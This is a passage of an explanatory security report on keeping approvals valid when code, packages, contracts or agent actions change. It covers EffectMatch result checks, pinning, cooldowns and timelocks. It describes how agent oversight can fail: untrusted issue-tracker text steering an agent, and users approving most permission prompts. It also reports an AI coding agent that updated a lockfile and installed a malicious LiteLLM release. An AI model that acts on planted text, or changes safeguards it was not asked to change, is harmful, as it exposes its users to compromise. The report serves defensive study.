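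The graph is weakest where it reaches a remote service. If the service doesn't prove which software it is running, ClosureBound can record only its URL and its published contract, and the backend can change while the URL stays the same. Zhu and Wang let a policy require stronger evidence for a payment than for reading documentation, but the operator has to supply that evidence.

### Approving a result

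An overseer often cares more about what an action does than about which code does it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that ties an approval to the expected result.

In their example, an agent asks to change invoice 4711 in a database from "pending" to "paid". The database has a *trigger*, a rule that runs automatically when somebody edits an invoice, and this one also sends an unapproved notification. The agent's command contains no sign of it. EffectMatch handles the request as follows:

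1. The application writes down the changes it approves, in this case one change to one invoice and nothing else.
2. EffectMatch ties this approval to the current state of the task and to a single run. If somebody blocks the supplier in the meantime, the approval no longer applies.
3. It runs the command inside a database transaction without making the changes permanent, and records everything that changed.
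4. It compares the recorded changes with the approved ones. Here it finds an extra notification, so it cancels both changes and prevents later steps from treating the invoice as paid.

EffectMatch compares the approved changes, `A`, with the changes that occurred, `E`. It accepts the run only if `E = A` and it can establish that `E` includes every change the run made. If it can't establish this, it treats the result as uncertain and stops the steps that depend on that result.

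Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a good enough reviewer could catch these problems beforehand. They prepared 38 pairs of cases in which the information available before the run was identical, but one case had a hidden harmful effect and the other did not. A reviewer who approves `x` of the harmless cases must also approve their `x` harmful counterparts, so it can stop at most `38 − x` harmful cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, allowed eight harmless cases and stopped 30 harmful ones, for a total of 38, which a more capable model could not have beaten. Comparing the results allowed all 38 harmless cases and stopped all 38 harmful ones.

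In a larger test, they replayed 206 tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, three times each. They left out a step in some runs and repeated a step in others:

| | No check | Cancel after any tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results saved in 618 normal runs | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong results saved in 618 runs with a step left out | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong results saved in 618 runs with a step repeated | 138 | 138 | 0 |

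Many of the altered runs still ended correctly, and EffectMatch let those through. Comparing a digest of the code or the list of calls would have flagged them all as changes.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the approved results given to EffectMatch came from earlier correct runs. For twelve of the tasks, the researchers instead worked out the approved result from the customer's request and the business's rules before anything ran. EffectMatch then stopped all 117 wrong results and saved all 36 correct ones. This is better evidence, but someone had to write those rules. Writing rules is practical for refunds and invoices, where a program can calculate the right outcome. It would be much harder for a request such as "tidy up the website", where the developer may not know the right result until they see it.

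The researchers removed parts of the system to see what each one did. One test kept the comparison but no longer tied the permission to the result that had passed it. After EffectMatch checked an invoice marked "paid", a different version marked "cancelled" replaced it. The altered system saved the wrong version in all 20 trials, while the full system rejected it every time. This is the same mistake as computing the digest of `deploy.sh` and then opening the path again.

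EffectMatch was also connected to three live agents. The agents produced the right result in all 54 runs, but EffectMatch initially saved only 51 of those results. After a correction to how EffectMatch handled the end of a run, the other three runs were repeated successfully. In a timing test on 18 tasks, the checked version typically took about four times as long, but this added only about a millisecond because the tasks ran on a local simulator.

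With a remote service, EffectMatch usually can't hold changes back for inspection. In a test on GitHub's issue tracker, the researchers changed an issue's title from outside after the agent's request. EffectMatch reread the issue and detected the difference in all 40 trials. It could stop the next step, but the changes on GitHub remained.

Maya could use a simple form of result checking in her exchange. Many routers let customers set the smallest amount they will accept, and cancel the exchange if it would return less. If her own account makes that comparison after the call, the check works whichever version of the router runs. It doesn't limit what the router does with her allowance the next day.

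### Conditional requests

For decades, the web has had a way to tie a request to a particular version of a document. When a server sends a document, it can include an *ETag*, a short label for the current version. When a client submits an edit, it can send the label back in a field named `If-Match`. If the document has changed since then, the server rejects the edit and returns the error code 412, "Precondition Failed".

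Suppose an assistant fetches a customer's record labeled `"v7"` and proposes a new delivery address, which the developer approves. A colleague then edits the record, and the label becomes `"v8"`. The assistant's request still contains `"v7"`, so the server rejects it, and the developer can look at the new record before deciding again. If the server compares the labels and makes the edit in one operation, there is no gap between the two steps, as in the databases that Zheng and colleagues tested.

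The label identifies the record, not the software that handles it. The operator can rewrite the service while the record stays at `"v7"`, so the request will pass the check and the new code will process it. The operator also controls the labels and whether the server honors the condition, so this method protects against accidental conflicts between honest users but not against the operator.

### What a digest does not cover

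With a remote service, the caller has nothing to compute a digest from. Behavioral tests can detect some changes. Attestation can give the caller a digest signed by the hardware, but few services offer attestation.

A program that reads data while it runs can also behave differently without any change to its code. If `deploy.sh` gets the name of the storage area from a company website, whoever edits that website can change where the files go without changing the script's digest. Including the data in the binding would work for a settings file, but not for data that must be current, such as a price or a weather forecast.

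For an AI agent, the line between code and data is less clear. A skill's instructions might tell the agent to read a project's issue tracker and fix the most urgent problem. Anyone who can write in the tracker can influence what the agent does, and even a complete digest of the skill doesn't cover what they write. Limits on the result are more useful because they apply whatever the agent has read.

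If a reviewer misses malicious code, the approved digest will cover that code too. A team that created its lockfile while the malicious `flatmap-stream` was available, and got the affected version of `event-stream`, would have recorded the correct digest of the malicious code. Each later installation would have confirmed that the files matched the ones the team had approved. The lockfile would also have kept out any clean version the author had since published.

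## Should a target be frozen, delayed or left free to change?

A lockfile blocks fixes to a package as well as malicious updates. Someone who controls which changes reach users can freeze the target, delay changes, or accept them immediately. The best choice depends on how quickly people notice a bad change and how much harm the old version could do in the meantime.

### Code that nobody could repair

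In 2017, many organizations kept ether in multisignature wallets from the software company Parity. Each wallet was a small contract that used `DELEGATECALL` to run most of its code from one shared contract, called a library. The library's address was written into each wallet's own code, which was permanent, so nobody could switch a wallet to different code.

The library needed a setup step that nobody had carried out. On 6 November, a user named devops199 completed it, became the library's owner, and destroyed the library with `SELFDESTRUCT`. Hundreds of wallets, holding about $155 million in ether, lost the code they needed to make payments. Parity later supported a change to Ethereum itself that would have restored the library, but ether holders voted against it.

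If the wallets had been upgradeable, their owners could have switched them to a new library. Ethereum has since blocked this use of `SELFDESTRUCT`, but an ordinary bug in permanent code can still lock up money.

An upgrade can lock up money too. In May 2023 the lending service Aave replaced the contract that set some of its interest rates on Polygon, a blockchain compatible with Ethereum. The new contract accepted only the form of call that Aave's lending contract used on Ethereum. The lending contract on Polygon used a slightly different form, so deposits, repayments and withdrawals in the affected tokens failed. Wang and colleagues call this kind of mismatch an interface collision.

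Users could not access about $110 million for a week. Aave's developers soon understood the problem, but the fix had to go through a public vote and a waiting period like any other change. Those steps protect users from hostile upgrades, but here they delayed a repair that users badly wanted. Aave's users did get their money back, whereas Parity's customers had no upgrade process that could recover theirs.

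### What pinning costs

*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) measured what happens when a project pins its direct dependencies, the packages it names itself. The study took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other GitHub projects as they stood in September 2022 and made a copy of each with every direct dependency pinned. It then used an npm option that ignores anything published after a given date to work out what each project would have installed at five points over a year, assuming that nobody updated the pinned versions during that time.

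| Average per project | As its developers wrote it | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| References that accept new versions automatically | 432 | 428 |
| Dependencies with a known vulnerability | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Packages installed in more than one version | 22.4 | 23.5 |

Pinning increased the number of vulnerable dependencies by 27% and outdated ones by 47%, but it removed only about 1% of the opportunities for a malicious update. The median GitHub project had 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies, and its developers could pin only the direct ones.

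The effect also depends on the size of the project. For a project with `n` packages in total, He and colleagues' model estimates that pinning changes the logarithm of the number of open references by about

`−0.519 + 0.084 ln(n)`.

That works out to about 23% fewer open references for 20 packages and 9% fewer for 150, but 6% more for 1,000. He et al. put the turning point at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects had at least that many.

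Pinning can add openings because of how npm handles version conflicts. Suppose the company website also uses `color-names` directly and pins it to 1.1.0, while `page-maker` needs 1.1.2 or later. No single version satisfies both, so npm installs two copies, and each can bring in other packages with their own version ranges. Most other installers allow only one version of a package, so the installation would fail.

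The title is too broad, because the result applies to pinning only direct dependencies. He et al. recommend that applications use a lockfile, which also fixes the transitive dependencies, and 44% of the GitHub projects had one. They also counted opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks, and assumed that every package was equally likely to be the target. A team that updated its pinned versions every month would have fewer known vulnerabilities than the simulated projects, which went a year without updates.

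Security specialists have generally rated pinning higher. In an earlier survey that He and colleagues cite, 17 experts and 134 developers ranked it among the top three safeguards for value relative to cost. Pinning by digest also protected some users of `tj-actions/changed-files`.

He and his colleagues also simulated a shared effort in which the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pin their dependencies and review every update. This reduced the average reach of an attack by 30%. The reduction would be 76% if npm let those packages pass their complete lockfiles on to users. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that the maintainers review updates immediately and recognize every malicious one.

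Freezing does the most harm when nobody maintains the frozen versions. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined projects that use Maven, a package system for Java. When a fix came out before the public learned of the flaw, most projects missed the chance to install it early. Most of the delay came before anyone had proposed the update.

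A freeze also lasts only until somebody lifts it. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes an experimental project that depended on LiteLLM. During an attack on that package, an AI coding agent updated the project's lockfile, and the update installed the malicious version and ran it. The lockfile worked as designed, but the agent was allowed to change it.

### Waiting before installing a new version

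A waiting period, which programmers often call a *cooldown*, keeps new versions out until they have been public for a certain time. If the wait is `D`, it protects a project from a malicious version only when

`F + R < D`.

Here `F` is the time until somebody finds the problem, and `R` is the time from then until the registry removes the version or a warning reaches the person about to install it.

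For well-known packages, `F + R` is often a few hours. In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of `chalk`, `debug` and other npm packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were available for about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. A month earlier, malicious versions of the programming tool Nx had been available for four to five hours. *Dependency cooldowns* reports that this was long enough for the attackers to steal secrets from thousands of developers.

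William Woodruff, a security engineer, reviewed ten past attacks in November 2025. Eight had lasted less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have kept most of them out (Nesbitt, *package managers need to cool down*, 2026). *on dependency cooldowns* (2025), a reply written the next day, agreed only that such waits are easy to set up.

Newer reviews have mostly supported Woodruff. GitHub reviewed 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026 and concluded that a delay could have stopped most of the short-lived ones. Tassio (2026) compared detection times in GitHub's database of security warnings with npm download figures and recommended an eight-day delay.

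These reviews may make waiting look more effective than it is. Attacks on popular packages attract attention quickly, and a review can't include an attack that nobody has found. In a 2020 study cited by He and colleagues, malicious packages took an average of 209 days to be removed, so a seven-day wait would have done little against them.

The earlier cases in this report differ in the same way:

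| Case | Time available | Would a seven-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Under two hours on PyPI | Yes |
| `tj-actions`, 2025 | About 21 hours | Not if the tool judged the old tag by its original date |
| `event-stream`, 2018 | 52 days | No, although it would have shortened the exposure by a week |

A delay would have kept out the October version of LiteLLM because LiteLLM's staff removed it so quickly. That version came from a compromised build, and GitHub warns that a delay does little against a compromised build system. The time until discovery mattered more than how the attacker got in. But an attacker who expects people to wait can write code that stays inactive for a month.

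Moved references need a different protection. Nesbitt notes that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, measures an action's age from the date of its tagged commit. A version tagged 100 days ago but released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day wait. Pinning by digest closes this gap. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) reports that PyPI has closed a similar gap for Python packages by refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old.

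### How long people wait, and what it costs them

Nesbitt's survey of tools shows how much the waits vary:

| Tool | Wait | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code, for automatic extension updates | 2 hours | Manual updates and some trusted publishers |
| gem.coop, a Ruby package server, if the user chooses it | 48 hours | None mentioned |
| Dependabot | 3 days | Security updates |
| Debian's testing version | 2 to 10 days | Shorter for urgent updates |
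| Snyk's automatic upgrade proposals | 21 days | Users can't change it |

Few projects had chosen to use Dependabot's wait before it became the default in July 2026. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, looked at 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. In the first ten months after GitHub offered the setting, 135 of them (9%) turned it on, and none later removed it entirely. The most common choice was seven days. Many developers made the change because a program that checks project settings had warned them, so defaults and reminders probably have a strong influence on these decisions.

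A company can also enforce a wait for everyone. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a server between a company and the public registries. It refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days. The ones Jurković looked at were ordinary releases. Such a server would also stop a coding agent from installing a new version, if the agent can't bypass it.

If each developer has to configure the wait before installing new releases, some will get it wrong. Nesbitt's *Package Manager Trends* (2026) mentions an attack on Nx in which an old version of the installer pnpm had ignored the setting. Newer versions of npm and pnpm report an error for settings they don't recognize. According to Gooding's *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (2026), Rust's installer, Cargo, will offer a wait in Rust 1.100, but only to users who turn it on.

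The more serious drawback of a delay is that it can hold back a security fix. If attackers are already exploiting version 1.1.2 of `color-names`, waiting a week for 1.1.3 leaves users exposed for another week. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) says security updates skip the wait for this reason. If the tool relies on a public warning that somebody else has reviewed, an attacker can't skip the wait just by labelling a release "security fix".

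This exception misses fixes released before the flaw is publicly known, which the Maven study found sometimes happens. A project that updates immediately gets such a fix before attackers can read about the flaw, but waiting a week loses up to a week of that head start.

### If everyone waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that delaying an update works by letting other people get hacked first. If everyone waited a week, nobody would be left to discover that a new version was malicious, and all the projects would install it a week later.

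Much of the search for malicious code doesn't depend on victims, however. Security companies can download and scan a new version as soon as it appears, whatever their customers' settings. Maintainers can also notice a release they didn't make. With `tj-actions`, software that monitored network connections detected the attack. Waiting gives these people and programs more time to find malicious code before it reaches everyone else.

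The objection still has some force. The March attack on LiteLLM came to light because a user's computer ran out of memory, and a puzzled user reported the first sign of trouble with `event-stream`. Scanners might have taken longer to find either attack. They would have particular trouble with code that activates only on a chosen victim's machine, as the code aimed at Copay did. If everyone waited, `F` would probably rise for some attacks, and a three-day wait that works now might become too short.

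A registry could avoid relying on early users by holding back each new version for everyone while scanners examine it. Debian does something similar, releasing a new version first to people who have chosen the unstable edition and moving it to the testing edition after 2 to 10 days. A delay for everyone protects users who have never heard of waiting periods, but the registry then has to decide which urgent fixes to release without the delay.

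### Timelocks on smart contracts

A *timelock* applies a wait to contract upgrades. If Maya's router had a two-day timelock, an upgrade would work like this:

1. The administrator submits the address V2 to the timelock contract, which publishes the planned change.
2. For two days, R keeps running the code at V1. Anyone can read the code at V2, and Maya can withdraw her allowance.
3. If nobody with the power to cancel has done so, the administrator can complete the upgrade.

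The condition is the same as for packages, except that `R` is now the time users need to withdraw their money or maintainers need to cancel the change. A two-day timelock is too short if withdrawals take a week, as ordinary withdrawals from some networks built on Ethereum do.

The lending service Compound and the token exchange Uniswap have used two-day timelocks. Aave has used one day for most changes and seven days for changes to the voting system. These delays are in addition to several days of voting.

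A timelock could have helped in many of the malicious upgrades that Wang and colleagues collected, because most followed the theft of a private key. The thief could still submit a malicious version, but it would have to stay in public view for two days before it took effect. This protection requires that the thief can't shorten the wait, so Compound's timelock also delays any change to the wait itself.

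For a delay to help, somebody also has to be watching. In 2023, an attacker took over Atlantis Loans through its public voting process, which takes days, after the project's developers had left. Users could have withdrawn their allowances before the process ended if they had known about the vote.

A timelock also slows down repairs. In September 2021, an upgrade at Compound contained a bug that paid some users far too many reward tokens, putting about $80 million at risk. Nobody could stop the payments, and people could keep claiming the excess tokens during the week or so that a repair took to get through voting and the timelock. A public delay is also risky when the flaw is still secret, because attackers can find it by comparing the old and new code, then exploit it before the repair takes effect.

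Many projects therefore allow emergency changes. Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, has a twelve-member council that can upgrade it without delay if nine members agree. This saves time in an emergency, but users have to trust any nine members, and the security of their keys, as much as they would trust an administrator with no timelock.

Attackers can also exploit an emergency exception to a delay. Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, let a two-thirds majority approve an urgent proposal after only one day. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a malicious proposal, waited a day, and then, in a single transaction, borrowed enough cryptocurrency to gain that majority and passed the proposal. The project lost about $182 million.

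A narrower exception lets a small group pause a contract but not replace its code. If somebody misuses this power, users may temporarily lose access to their money, but whoever paused the contract can't take it. The power to pause would not have shortened the week at Aave, where the money was already inaccessible.

### When to ask for approval again

An overseer who accepts some changes still has to decide which ones need a new approval. The simplest rule is to require one after every change, which takes no judgment about which changes matter. The more often the target changes, the more approvals this rule requires. In Hossen's repositories, about one commit in ten would have ended an approval.

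In Bharti's data, about 1.5% of the entries in the MCP registry changed in some way on a typical day, and about 0.2% had a new description. A user with 20 average servers would get roughly 107 approval requests a year if every change to an entry triggered one, but only 15 if just new descriptions did. Checking the tools themselves, rather than the registry entries, could produce quite different numbers.

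Bharti found that checking only the servers that change often works badly. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught only about 20% of the established servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends comparing digests, rechecking a description whenever its digest changes, and occasionally checking the whole registry.

Frequent approval requests lose their value if people stop reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many harmful ones people would accept. But a developer who has just approved thirty harmless requests has little reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

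Browser warnings provide better evidence, because a browser shows them only when it has found a possible problem. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million warnings. Chrome users continued past 70% of the warnings about a website's security certificate, and Firefox users continued past 33%. Repetition may explain part of this gap, because Firefox could remember a user's decision about a site permanently, while Chrome would ask again later. It can't explain the whole gap, because the two warnings also looked different.

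People may also ignore requests. Tanaka and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which developers accepted only about a third of automated update proposals, though projects that received the proposals still updated 1.6 times as often as projects that didn't. Ignoring a request keeps the old version in place, which is safer than accepting a malicious update but may leave a known flaw unfixed.

Asking for approval again only when permissions grow, as Chrome does for extensions, produces far fewer requests. The rule works best if permissions are narrow. `postmark-mcp` already had permission to send email, so it needed no new permission to add a hidden copy to every message. Many packages can do anything the program that loads them can do, so they have no separate list of permissions to compare.

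A third rule is to ask only about *material* changes, those that could have altered the overseer's decision. The publisher shouldn't decide which changes are material. For example, a project could accept small releases automatically and review only those that change the version's first number. But He and colleagues point out that attackers often disguise malicious updates as minor fixes. An attacker could avoid this project's review by leaving the first number unchanged.

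The overseer can instead list the important changes in advance and have a separate program check for them. For a deployment script, the list might include a new destination for the files, a new package and any command that deletes data. The program should also treat a change as important if it can't determine what the change does. It will still miss anything the overseer forgot to list, as happened with the hazards outside Zheng and colleagues' conditions, so this approach is better suited to a narrow task, such as paying an invoice, than to running arbitrary code.

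### Limits that work without detecting a change

Some protections reduce the damage from a bad change even if nobody notices the change. An exact allowance limits Maya's losses whatever code the administrator installs, but she has to approve a new one for each exchange.

An expiry date limits how long a forgotten approval can do harm. Suppose the router has a 1% chance of a harmful upgrade each year. If Maya's allowance stays open for three years, the chance of a harmful upgrade during that time is about 3%. If it expires after 30 days, the chance is about 0.08%.

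Ordinary ERC-20 allowances don't expire, but Uniswap's Permit2 contract can add a time limit. Maya gives Permit2 a large allowance once, then signs a smaller permission that lets the router spend up to a set amount until a set date. Permit2 can't be upgraded, so nobody can change its code to misuse her large allowance. But nobody can repair a bug in it either, and Parity's customers had the same problem.

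Narrow permissions limit what a changed target can reach. Nesbitt reports that version 12 of npm no longer runs a package's installation scripts unless the user has put the package on a list. This stops an unlisted malicious package from running scripts at installation, though it can still act when a program loads it. The link checker from the earlier example needs access only to the pages it checks. If the developer sends it only pages that are already public, the operator gains little by secretly copying them.

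Limits can also reduce the number of permission prompts. Anthropic found in internal use that restricting Claude Code's access to files and the network, then letting it work freely within those limits, cut prompts by 84%. The developer decides on the limits once instead of approving many separate commands.

Easy revocation helps if there is time to use it. Maya can set her allowance to zero with one transaction, but she first has to know that the router has become dangerous, and the attacker may act before she does. In the Socket theft, the attacker had finished before the company's staff learned of it. Revocation works better as a routine, such as removing every unused allowance once a month, than as a response to an attack.

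### Which policy suits which target

| Target | Policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A deployment script and the files it reads | Freeze them by digest and ask again after any change | The overseer can see exactly what changed, and an error can destroy data |
| Packages in an application | Use a lockfile, wait about a week for ordinary updates, and review security fixes at once | Most known attacks on popular packages end within days, but old versions collect known flaws |
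| GitHub actions | Freeze them with a lockfile or commit digests | Somebody can move a tag without changing its name |
| A small contract with one simple job | Make it permanent after careful testing | A short contract is easier to check, and nobody can replace it later |
| A large contract that holds users' money | Use a timelock longer than users need to leave, with a limited power to pause | It will probably need repairs, and stolen keys are a common cause of hostile upgrades |
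| A remote tool that handles unimportant data | Let it change, but restrict what it receives | The user can't freeze it, and repeated approval would cost more than most mistakes |
| A weather or price service | Let its answers change, and check that they are plausible | A frozen answer would be useless |

A remote service that can move money or delete records fits none of these rows well. The customer usually can't freeze its code or delay an update, and a mistake may be permanent. It is safer to approve each payment or deletion separately, with a fixed recipient and amount or an exact list of records, and to have a system outside the service enforce those limits.
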